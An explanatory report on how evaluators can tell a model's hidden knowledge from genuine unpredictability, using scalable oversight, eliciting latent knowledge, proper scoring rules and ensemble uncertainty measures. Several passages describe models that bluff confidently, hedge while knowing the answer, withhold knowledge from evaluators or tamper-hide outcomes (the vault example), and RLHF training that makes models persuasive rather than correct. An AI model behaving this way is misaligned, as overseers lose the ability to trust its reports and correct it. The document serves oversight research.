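# Telling an evaluator's ignorance from genuine unpredictability when judging AI systems

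## Why an evaluator's uncertainty has two possible causes

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on evaluators to tell good answers from bad ones. An evaluator may be a person, a group, or a weaker AI system. Often the evaluator can't tell which answer to a question is right, for one of two reasons. The model may have information that the evaluator lacks, as when a model trained on most of the chemical literature answers someone who never studied chemistry. Or nobody may have the information, as with the result of a coin toss next Tuesday. The evaluator is equally uncertain in both cases, but should try to get the information from the model in the first and accept "I can't tell" in the second, since nobody could give a better answer.

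Getting this wrong does damage because developers use evaluators' judgements to train and select models. The Alignment Project, an international fund for AI safety research, describes the usual process, in which a model does tasks, human raters say which results they prefer, and developers use those preferences to train it further. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, have a similar influence because developers tend to keep the models and methods that score well. If an evaluator habitually mistakes one kind of answer for another, the model will end up producing more of the wrong kind.

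### Evaluators who know less than the model

Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding good behaviour correctly when people cannot efficiently judge it. In an example from The Alignment Project, a model writes code for raters who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A developer can fix a shortage of rater hours by paying for more, but more hours do not help a rater who lacks the knowledge. Most proposals try to break a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by giving the rater an AI assistant or having two models debate. *Comprehension Audits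 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

Evaluators also have less knowledge to add as models improve. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the original gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That approach helps only as long as people know things the model doesn't, and an evaluator who knows nothing about a question would simply be accepting the model's answer unchecked.

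*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes where this leads for test-writing: a "post-comprehension regime" defined by several conditions. One is that people cannot verify a reference answer even when a model supplies it. Another is that people can no longer tell a really hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one, which closely resembles the chemistry-or-coin problem.

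Latent knowledge is information a model holds that would support a confident and correct answer about something its evaluators cannot observe or check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and evaluators approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look good. But a model that correctly predicts the footage from a tampered camera must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The evaluators would reject the plan if they had that information.

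Training a model to give correct answers doesn't ensure that it reports what it believes. Developers can reliably reward correct answers only on questions where they know the answers themselves. On those questions, a model that reports what it believes gives the same answers as a model that reports what a person watching the footage would believe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a model that answers with whatever the evaluator would believe an "evaluation simulator".

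Friedl and colleagues make explicit what Christiano and colleagues had left implicit, that "latent" means hidden from the party asking the question, whether or not the model can see the answer. In one of their examples, a drone streams its laser-scanner readings to both a human operator and the AI, but only the AI can interpret them. In another, someone asks a weather-reporting model whether the sun was shining, but neither the model nor its developers have any measurement of sunshine, so the model has to guess from temperature, rain and wind. A fact that is hidden from the evaluator may therefore be unknown to the model too. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that models often hold relevant knowledge before they reliably express it, but an evaluator still can't tell from this whether a model knows the answer to a particular question.

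### One hundred questions

Suppose an evaluator has 100 yes-or-no questions for a model. Fifty are about future tosses of a fair coin. The other 50 are about facts the model knows, and the right answer is yes for 25 of them and no for 25. The evaluator can't tell which questions are which, perhaps because all 100 are written in a technical notation that only the model can read. The evaluator's credence in "yes", meaning the probability they assign to it given what they know, is 50% for every question.

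The facts are split evenly between yes and no so that 50% is a sensible credence for someone who knows nothing about them. The evaluator is therefore making no error that more careful thought would correct. The model's credences are 50% on the coin tosses but close to 0% or 100% on the facts.

An evaluator who had the model's information would no longer be uncertain about the facts. That part of the evaluator's uncertainty is the knowledge gap. The evaluator would still be just as uncertain about the coin tosses, and this uncertainty, which remains after pooling the evaluator's information with the model's, is called residual uncertainty. The example puts the two kinds in separate questions, but most real questions contain some of each. Whether a bridge will survive the next ten years depends on the state of its welds, about which a model might have inspection data, and on floods that nobody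 can foresee.

A question is called impossible if a model should be uncertain about the answer given everything it knows. The answer need not be random. A stranger's birthday is a fixed fact that the stranger knows, but for a model that has never come across the date, the question is as impossible as predicting a coin toss.

### Four things the model may be doing

When the evaluator puts a question to the model, the model either knows the answer or doesn't, and it either commits itself or hedges.

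| | The model gives a firm yes or no | The model reports that it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows | It knows and says so: reward the answer | It knows and hedges: press for the answer |
| The model does not know | It bluffs: penalise the answer | It does not know and says so: accept the report |

The evaluator can see which column an answer falls in. The row is hidden, and the right response depends on it.

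It is easy to get a language model to bluff. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A model's tone is poor evidence of which row an answer belongs in, because a guess often doesn't sound like one. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with publicly available weights on 142 factual questions. Each question was asked once in full and once without the detail that identifies its subject, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise answered as though the question were complete. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think"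 or "might". Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and the study counted only unprompted hedges, so models might do better if they had more time to reason or were asked directly how confident they were.

A model that knows the answer but hedges is harder to catch, because there is no wrong answer to point to. It may hedge without any plan to deceive. An evaluation simulator, for example, would report 50% on all hundred questions because that is what the evaluator believes.

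### What each mistake costs

Suppose the evaluator assumes that whatever looks unknowable is unknowable, and gives full marks for any report of 50%. This is fair for the coin tosses, but on questions of fact it lets the model get full marks without telling the evaluator anything. A model whose goals conflict with the evaluator's can withhold what it knows, and a model without such goals can skip working out the answer, because reporting 50% scores just as well. In the vault example, the evaluator would accept a report that nobody can say whether the diamond is really there.

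An evaluator who assumes that every question has an answer the model ought to produce will mistake honest reports on the coin tosses for evasion and mark them down. Ordinary accuracy scoring already penalizes such reports. It gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess about a coin toss earns half a point on average, while an honest "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found only one that could give any credit for admitting ignorance. A follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), cites the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly every question, got more than three quarters of them wrong, and still scored slightly higher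 on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it abstained when unsure. Better models will not solve this problem, since some questions will stay unanswerable however much a model knows.

Demanding firm answers creates another problem when the evaluator cannot check them, because the model is then rewarded for sounding right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters approve of. Approval rose by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely changed. In question answering, raters also marked more wrong arguments as right with complete confidence. The raters could in principle have found the right answers in those tasks, but nobody can work out beforehand how a coin toss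 will land, so a firm answer about one can only be persuasive.

Insisting on answers does bring out the fifty facts, but it also brings out fifty guesses stated in the same tone. The evaluator could not tell beforehand which questions would get facts and which would get guesses, and still cannot tell from the answers.

### Putting numbers on uncertainty

A yes or no answer can't show that the model is guessing. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable, so if the question is whether a fair coin will land heads, both yes and no are honest. An evaluator who wants to know how uncertain the model is has to ask for its credence, and then needs a way to judge that number.

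One standard is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives probability *p* happen in a fraction *p* of cases. Language models can be quite well calibrated, at least before developers fine-tune them. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) note in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* that when such a model gives option A a 30% probability in a multiple-choice test, A is right about 30% of the time. But a calibrated forecast can be uninformative. If about half of a hundred questions will come out yes, someone who answers 50% to all of them is calibrated but has told the evaluator nothing about which ones will.

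Entropy measures the uncertainty in a credence. For a yes-or-no question with credence *p*, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, the most a yes-or-no question can have. A credence of 90% leaves about 0.47 bits, and certainty leaves none. The evaluator has one bit of uncertainty on each of the hundred questions, whether it comes from a coin flip or from the evaluator's lack of knowledge.

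To grade a credence against what actually happened, forecasters often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is (report − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower scores are better. Someone who reports 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0.64 if it turns out to be no. For a forecaster whose true credence is *p* and who reports *r*, the expected score is

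*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster cannot control the last term, and the squared term is smallest when *r* = *p*, so the forecaster does best by reporting their true credence. With a credence of 0.7, an honest report has an average penalty of 0.21, while an exaggerated report of 1 has an average penalty of 0.30. A formula that rewards honesty in this way is called a proper scoring rule. The guarantee holds when the grader uses the true outcome. For a coin toss, the grader can wait for the coin to land, but waiting may not help with a fact that the evaluator cannot check.

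Statisticians draw a similar distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a predictor's lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice) comes from the process itself, and more information of the kind under consideration would not reduce it. Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate both with Swedish lakes. A language model's uncertainty about which country contains Lake Vänern is epistemic, because a better-informed model would answer Sweden. Its uncertainty about how to continue the sentence "Sweden has beautiful" is mostly aleatoric, because "lakes", "landscapes" and "cities" would all fit. Both terms describe a single predictor, whereas the evaluator's problem involves two predictors with different information. Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric, since a coin toss that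 is pure chance to a spectator may be predictable to someone who can measure the throw.

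## Unpredictable to whom, and with what resources

Whether a question is unpredictable depends on who is trying to answer it, so an exact version of the distinction has to specify what both the evaluator and the model have to go on. Let *Y* be the answer, *E* the evaluator's information and *M* the model's. The conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*E*) is the average number of bits of uncertainty about *Y* left to someone who knows *E* and reasons perfectly from it. Someone who also knew *M* would have *H*(*Y*|*E*,*M*) bits left. Information theorists call the difference between these two quantities conditional mutual information and write it *I*(*Y*;*M*|*E*). It follows that

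*H*(*Y*|*E*) = *I*(*Y*;*M*|*E*) + *H*(*Y*|*E*,*M*).

The mutual information is the knowledge gap, and *H*(*Y*|*E*,*M*) is the residual uncertainty.

On the hundred questions, the evaluator's uncertainty adds up to 100 bits, one for each question. The model's information would remove the 50 bits about the facts but none of the 50 about the coin tosses, so the knowledge gap and the residual uncertainty are 50 bits each.

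These are averages, and in a single case the model's information can leave the evaluator less certain than before. For example, someone who is 90% sure that a bridge is sound might drop to 50% after reading the inspection data. Their uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to one bit, even though they are better informed.

The evaluator can work out their total uncertainty from their own credences, but not how it splits. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias could be anything. The probability of heads is one half for both, because the second coin's possible biases average out to one half. They also ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would again say 50%, though a dictionary would give the answer. To split their uncertainty, an evaluator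 would need to know how the model's information bears on each answer. They might know that half of the hundred questions are factual, and therefore that the gap averages half a bit per question, without knowing which ones are factual.

### From a covered coin to a digit of pi

Suppose a coin has landed but a hand covers it. If the model has footage of the landing, the evaluator's one bit of uncertainty is entirely a knowledge gap. If nobody saw the coin land, that bit is residual uncertainty, even though the outcome is settled. For a coin about to be tossed, the classification likewise depends on whether the model has measurements of the throw.

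Uncertainty about tomorrow's weather is part ignorance and part genuine unpredictability. Suppose an evaluator knows only that it rains on 30% of days, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. A model with satellite data makes calibrated forecasts, giving a 90% chance of rain on a quarter of days and a 10% chance on the rest. Each forecast leaves 0.47 bits, so the knowledge gap is 0.41 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mixture in chaotic systems generally. An observer with limited computing power can't predict the exact state far ahead but can still learn which states are likely.

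The definition fails when the obstacle is computation. An evaluator without a computer would put the chance that some very distant digit of pi is odd at 50%. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, which the evaluator knows, so a perfect reasoner would already have the answer. *H*(*Y*|*E*) is therefore zero, and so are the knowledge gap and the residual uncertainty.

Whether a pseudorandom generator's output is predictable depends on the evaluator's computing power. The generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long string that looks random. Suppose that only the model has the 128-bit seed, and the evaluator has to predict a million bits of output. The entropy of the whole output is at most 128 bits, because the seed determines all of it. An evaluator with unlimited time could look at the first few hundred bits, try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, almost certainly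 find just one that fits, and predict the rest. A real evaluator couldn't try that many seeds and would have to guess every bit.

Friedl and colleagues describe a more practical case, a drone whose laser readings only the AI can interpret. The operator has the same readings, so the AI has no extra information about the scene as entropy measures it, and the knowledge gap is zero. But what the AI can tell from the readings is the kind of latent knowledge an evaluator wants to uncover.

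### Counting only what someone can compute

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the perfect reasoner with a limited one. They begin with a set V of prediction methods that someone is able to use. V might contain everything that runs on a laptop within an hour, or only simple linear formulas. Given some information *X*, each method *f* in V assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and the V-entropy is the average surprise under the best of them:

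*H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*) over methods *f* in V.

The usable information in *X*, also called V-information, is the amount by which *X* lowers this figure:

*I*ᵥ(*X*→*Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*).

It is never negative, provided that the methods in V can ignore *X*. If V contains every possible method, the definitions reduce to ordinary entropy and mutual information.

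Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But they contain almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the cipher. Decrypting them makes the information usable without adding any data. Ordinary information theory can't represent this gain, because no calculation on *X* can increase its mutual information with *Y* (the data processing inequality).

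Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the idea to ask how much usable information one source adds to another. With the evaluator's and the model's information in those places, the knowledge gap becomes

*H*ᵥ(*Y*|*E*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*E*,*M*),

and the residual uncertainty becomes *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*E*,*M*).

Hewitt and colleagues measured a quantity of this kind inside language models. They trained one probe to identify parts of speech from a basic representation of each word, trained another on that representation plus the activations of a later layer, and subtracted one result from the other. When they compared two later layers of ELMo, an early language model, directly, the first was 0.04 bits ahead of the second. The lead shrank to 0.02 bits when they counted only what each layer added to the basic representation. So the quantity can be measured, but the researchers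 had the correct parts of speech to train and test on, and an evaluator has no such labels for questions that nobody else can answer.

*V* should be the set of methods the evaluator can use, and this affects what *M* has to include. If *M* were only the model's raw data, the drone's operator would gain nothing from it, so *M* has to include the results of the model's calculations, such as a description of the scene or the digit of pi. For the generator, the seed is enough because the evaluator can run the program. The definition also assumes that the evaluator receives the model's conclusions as the model holds them, which is hard to ensure.

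If the model has computed the digit of pi and the evaluator has not, the evaluator has a one-bit knowledge gap. If neither can compute it, the bit is residual uncertainty, even though the digit is not random.

Some of the theory of scalable oversight deals only with gaps in computation. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes early work that assumed a human who can solve only problems in P and an AI that can solve problems in PSPACE. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE sets that limit on memory instead of steps, and computer scientists believe it contains much harder problems. The human has the whole problem in front of them and the answer follows from it, so ordinary entropy would put the knowledge gap at zero. Sometimes the AI can close the computational gap with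 something easy to check. To show that a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once, for example, the AI only has to supply one assignment of true and false that satisfies them.

### Why pseudorandom output passes for chance

A limited evaluator can't in general tell a question with a hidden answer from one with no answer to find. The reason comes from cryptography. Cryptographers call a generator *G* secure if every test *D* that runs in polynomial time gives nearly the same results on its output as on truly random bits:

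|Pr[*D*(*G*(*s*)) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*u*) = 1]| < negl(*k*).

Here *s* is a random seed of *k* bits, *u* is a truly random string of the same length as the output, and negl(*k*) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of *k*. Equivalently, no polynomial-time method can predict the next bit of the output noticeably better than guessing.

Finzi and colleagues prove that if the output has *n* bits and no polynomial-time test has an advantage greater than ε, then its entropy for an observer limited to polynomial time is more than *n* − 2 − *n*ε bits. Its ordinary entropy is only *k* bits. For the million-bit string above, the entropy is nearly a million bits for the limited observer, while the ordinary entropy is 128 bits. They also show that such an observer can learn almost no structure from the output, so studying more of it doesn't help.

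If secure generators exist, no fast procedure can reliably pick out which answers a model could have known by examining only the questions and their eventual answers. An evaluator who had such a procedure could run it on a record of coin tosses and on a string from a secure generator whose seed the model holds. The model could have known every bit of the string but none of the tosses, so the procedure would have to tell the two apart. But a generator is secure only if no fast procedure can tell its output from coin tosses better than chance.

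Cryptographically secure pseudorandom generators depend on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of modern cryptography assumes they do. Generators with a similar design are in everyday use. Finzi and colleagues mention JAX, a machine learning library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

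The argument rules out only a procedure that works on every possible set of questions. One could still work on ordinary questions, which usually contain clues. For example, a question about boiling points probably has a known answer, while one about next year's lottery doesn't. The argument also assumes that the evaluator sees only the questions and answers, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who inspects the model's internal calculations.

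A cooperative model can prove that it has the seed. The evaluator can ask for the next 20 bits and compare them with what the generator produces. A guesser would get them all right about once in a million attempts. But a model can't use this test to prove that it lacks the seed. If it says it can't predict the bits, the evaluator learns very little, since an honest model would say the same about a coin.

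### Questions without one right answer

The formulas assume that *Y* is well defined, but for some questions it isn't. For example, the answer to "Does Georgia have a larger area than Ireland?" is yes for the American state and no for the country. Someone who knew all three areas still couldn't answer without knowing which Georgia the questioner meant.

If the evaluator wrote the question, the evaluator knows which Georgia is meant and the model doesn't, so the model should ask. If the question came from an old test whose author is unavailable, the intended meaning is part of the residual uncertainty. Even then, a model that knows the areas should give the answer for each reading rather than just say "I can't tell."

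Two people may agree on all the facts about a patient and still disagree about whether a doctor should lie to spare her distress. For a question of value like this, an evaluator has to say what *Y* stands for before talking about a knowledge gap. It could be the verdict of a particular ethics committee, which is a factual matter that a model may be able to answer. Or it could be the morally correct answer, but philosophers dispute whether there is one, and someone who thinks there isn't has no *Y* to be uncertain about. A report of 50% is also hard to interpret, because it might mean that the model doesn't know, that people are evenly split, or that the considerations on both sides balance. An evaluator would learn more from an account of the disagreement and of which facts would change people's minds.

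Evaluating AI systems involves questions of judgement. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that developers can't safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. They use indirect tests instead, such as evaluations of honesty, and then have to judge how much the results reveal about the system's real aims. Well-informed people who accept the same test scores may never agree on how much weight those scores deserve, and a model with more facts than its evaluators might not settle the question either.

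### The dispute over the two labels

Researchers disagree about whether the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is real. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), writing as engineers in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the person building a model sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The label can therefore change with the model and its purpose. They still think the distinction is useful because it shows where more work could reduce uncertainty. It also helps engineers notice when events are linked. If all the bolts in a bridge come from one batch of unknown strength, the failure of one suggests that the others may be weak too.

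Hüllermeier and Waegeman show how uncertainty in machine learning can change from aleatoric to epistemic. Suppose a program sorts objects into two classes using a single measurement. Where the classes overlap, even the best program will make mistakes, so the uncertainty there is aleatoric. With a second measurement, the classes may separate completely, because the apparent randomness was due to something the program hadn't measured. But a program with more measurements also needs more data to learn from, so some epistemic uncertainty replaces the aleatoric uncertainty. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise concludes that the analyst chooses where the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty lies.

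Other researchers object that two categories are too few. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use "aleatoric" for several different quantities, including the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data and the spread in the data used to test it. These two can differ because a model needn't match the process that generates the data.

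One proposal starts from a decision and the loss that each possible mistake would bring. Uncertainty is then the loss a predictor expects from the action it believes is best. If the loss is squared error, this is the variance of the predictor's beliefs. If the loss is the logarithmic penalty used in information theory, it is their entropy. How much of the uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss, how the predictor learns, and which data it will get.

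*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* lists nine schools of thought and shows that some contradict each other. One definition equates epistemic uncertainty with disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, while another bases it on how many hypotheses remain. If a coin is known to have either two heads or two tails, epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be under the first definition but close to zero under the second, because only two hypotheses are left.

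The contradictions also matter in practice. The article cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, who compared standard estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty across twelve methods. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.8 for every method, so they largely measured the same thing. A score labelled "epistemic" therefore may not identify the questions a model could have answered.

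The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is even less clear for chatbots because they can ask for more information. At any point in a conversation, what the chatbot has heard so far leaves a fixed amount of uncertainty, which someone might call aleatoric. But asking the user one more question could remove it, which makes it look epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen considered a similar case in engineering and concluded that the uncertainty is epistemic until the investigator decides to stop.

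*Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a deliberately provocative blog post drafted with an AI model, defends the more radical view that "aleatoric" only describes what someone's own model cannot predict. Coins, dice and the thermal noise in a sensor all obey deterministic laws in classical physics, so a being with perfect measurements and unlimited computing power could predict them. The only possible exception the post allows is quantum measurement, which is truly random under some interpretations of quantum mechanics but not others.

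The post argues against objective chance, but the replies make the better case for it. One commenter notes that chaotic systems magnify tiny differences until they affect everyday objects, so quantum randomness may affect even a coin toss. Another estimates that a prediction of the atoms in a gas would fail after 30 or 40 collisions if it left out the gravitational effect of moving one electron an unimaginably small distance at the edge of the visible universe. An air molecule has that many collisions in less than a hundred-millionth of a second. Calling the gas predictable "in principle" means very little, since no physical device could make the prediction.

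Some practitioners treat chance as a feature of the world. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews a method for estimating earthquake hazards whose designers regard aleatory uncertainty as inherent in the phenomenon and insist on keeping it separate from epistemic uncertainty throughout. If they are right, there is a limit to prediction that no future model will get past. But knowing that the limit exists is little help to an evaluator who can't tell whether predictions on a particular question have reached it.

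### The version that evaluators need

An evaluator deciding whether to press a model for a better prediction needs to know whether that model could make one with the information and resources it has now. The evaluator doesn't need to settle whether chance is real. If a coin is about to land and the model has no measurements of the throw, the evaluator should accept an answer of 50%, whichever interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct.

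Tying the distinction to a particular evaluator and a particular model also answers the complaint that the boundary is a matter of choice. It is a choice when someone has to decide which extra data to imagine. But if the extra data are the contents of one actual model, whether they would change the evaluator's credences is a matter of fact, even if the evaluator can't easily find out. The classification can go out of date, because a later model may contain information this one lacks. An evaluator who accepts "I can't tell" today should therefore be prepared to put the same question to the next model.

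The evaluator still has to choose how long the model may work. A model that answers within a second may be right to give 50% for a digit of pi that it could compute in a day. "I can't tell" is the honest answer if the evaluator allows only a second, but an evaluator who allows a day should expect the digit.

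## Disagreement among predictors as a sign of missing knowledge

An evaluator who can't tell whether a question has a knowable answer could ask several predictors and see whether they agree. Well-informed predictors should all give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. If there is a fact to know, some predictors may know it and others not, in which case their forecasts will differ. Machine learning researchers have a standard formula based on this idea that divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

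The predictors are usually neural networks that a developer trains on the same task from different random starting points, which researchers call a deep ensemble. An ensemble usually has five to ten networks, because each one takes a lot of computation to train (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2022). Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that needs less computation (reviewed in Kang, Bakman and colleagues, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, 2025). The developer runs a single network many times and switches off a different random selection of its parts on each run.

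Suppose that each predictor gives a probability for "yes". The calculation then has three steps:

1. Average the forecasts and take the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Take the entropy of each forecast separately and average those entropies. This is the aleatoric part, because it is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after learning which predictor is right.
3. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total. The remainder is the epistemic part.

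In symbols, with *Y* for the answer and Θ for the predictor whose forecast is correct,

*H*(*Y*) = *H*(*Y*|Θ) + *I*(*Y*;Θ).

The remainder, the mutual information *I*(*Y*;Θ), is the number of bits that someone who starts from the average forecast can expect to gain by learning which predictor to trust. It is never negative, because the entropy of the average forecast is at least as large as the average entropy of the individual forecasts.

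| Forecasts for "yes" | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Nine at 0.5, one at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

If every predictor gives a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is one bit. Learning which predictor to trust wouldn't reduce it, so the whole bit counts as aleatoric. If half of them give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still one bit. But each prediction has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty on its own, so the other 0.92 bits count as epistemic.

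### Agreement without knowledge

Suppose several people try to answer the hundred questions from the start of this report. None of them can read the notation, so they all assign 50% to every question. The formula then gives 100 bits for the aleatoric part and zero for the epistemic part, although half of the questions are about facts the model has learned. Predictors who all lack the same fact will agree, so the formula attributes their uncertainty to chance even when the question is knowable.

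The formula measures disagreement within a group, not the knowledge gap between the evaluator and the model. The knowledge gap has the same mathematical form, but its extra information is whatever the model knows, while the extra information in the disagreement measure is only which predictor in the group is best. Knowing which predictor is best doesn't help if nobody in the group has the relevant fact.

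Adding the model to the group helps only a little. In the last row of the table, nine evaluators give 0.5 and a model that has the answer gives 0.99. The epistemic part is 0.08 bits, although an evaluator who trusted the model would lose 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The estimate is low because the average gives the one informed forecast no more weight than each of the nine uninformed ones. The evaluator could give the model more weight, but only if they already had reason to think it had the answer.

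The formula can also err in the other direction. Suppose half of a group of gamblers are 99% sure the next coin toss will be heads, and the other half are 99% sure of tails. The epistemic part is again 0.92 bits, although none of them knows anything about the toss. Language models that bluff can produce the same pattern. If three models each made up a different birthday for Kalai, as DeepSeek-V3 did in its three attempts, their disagreement wouldn't show that any of them knew the right date.

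### Whether the two parts measure different things

Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts is useful only if the two parts can vary separately. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They reimplemented nineteen methods, twelve of which produce the range of forecasts that the formula needs. For each of the twelve, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 would mean that both ranked the photographs identically. On CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller pictures, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

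Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, so a network has had less chance to learn about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could account for a correlation of 0.45 at most. When they paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with a separate detector of unfamiliar images, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.15. So it is possible to build two scores that measure different things, though recognising a strange-looking photograph is much easier than recognising what another model knows.

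The benchmark checked the aleatoric scores against disagreement among human annotators, which it treated as the correct value. This assumes that the annotators' disagreement is irreducible. But people who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart will disagree about a photograph that a dog breeder could label immediately. Their disagreement would come from missing knowledge, so a method that reproduced it perfectly would wrongly report it as irreducible.

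Human disagreement doesn't match either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty neatly. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) compared scores for both with how much people disagreed about the emotion on a face. The rank correlation was 0.657 for the aleatoric score and 0.586 for the epistemic one. The difference is statistically clear, but a high epistemic score still couldn't show someone whether the network lacked training or the face was ambiguous. An earlier paper, *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022), tested the same kind of data and found that ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best. Flipout, which adds random noise to a network's weights, produced epistemic uncertainty estimates of zero on the ambiguous faces examined.

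Wimmer and colleagues found problems in the formula itself, regardless of the data. They say that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should, among other properties, be highest for someone who knows nothing. A person who has no idea how a coin is biased might consider every probability of heads equally likely. The formula gives that person one bit of total uncertainty, with 0.72 bits aleatoric and only 0.28 epistemic. Someone who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails gets a full bit of epistemic uncertainty, despite having ruled out every other possibility.

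The 0.72 bits are misleading too. The toss involves zero bits of chance if the coin has two heads and one full bit if it is fair, and the person has no idea which is closer to the truth. The formula averages over all the possibilities, so the result mostly reflects the person's ignorance, even though it looks like a measurement of the coin. Wimmer and colleagues point out that this figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true amount of chance.

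### Why training doesn't produce honest doubt

A developer might try to avoid ensembles by training one predictor to report the uncertainty in its own probabilities. For a coin, it would report a range of possible biases, each with a weight, instead of just "50% heads". The range would be wide for a coin with few observed flips and narrow for one with many. Several groups have trained such predictors by scoring the reported range against what happened.

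Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that this training rewards false certainty. Suppose the penalty is the Brier score, averaged over the reported range. It then works out as

(average of the range − outcome)² + variance of the range.

Reporting a spread always increases a predictor's penalty. For example, someone who starts with no view about a coin and then sees one head and one tail should have beliefs centred on 0.5 with a variance of 0.05. If the coin is fair, reporting those beliefs has an expected penalty of 0.30, while claiming to know that the coin is exactly fair has a penalty of 0.25. Training therefore pushes the predictor to claim certainty about the bias, however many tosses it has seen.

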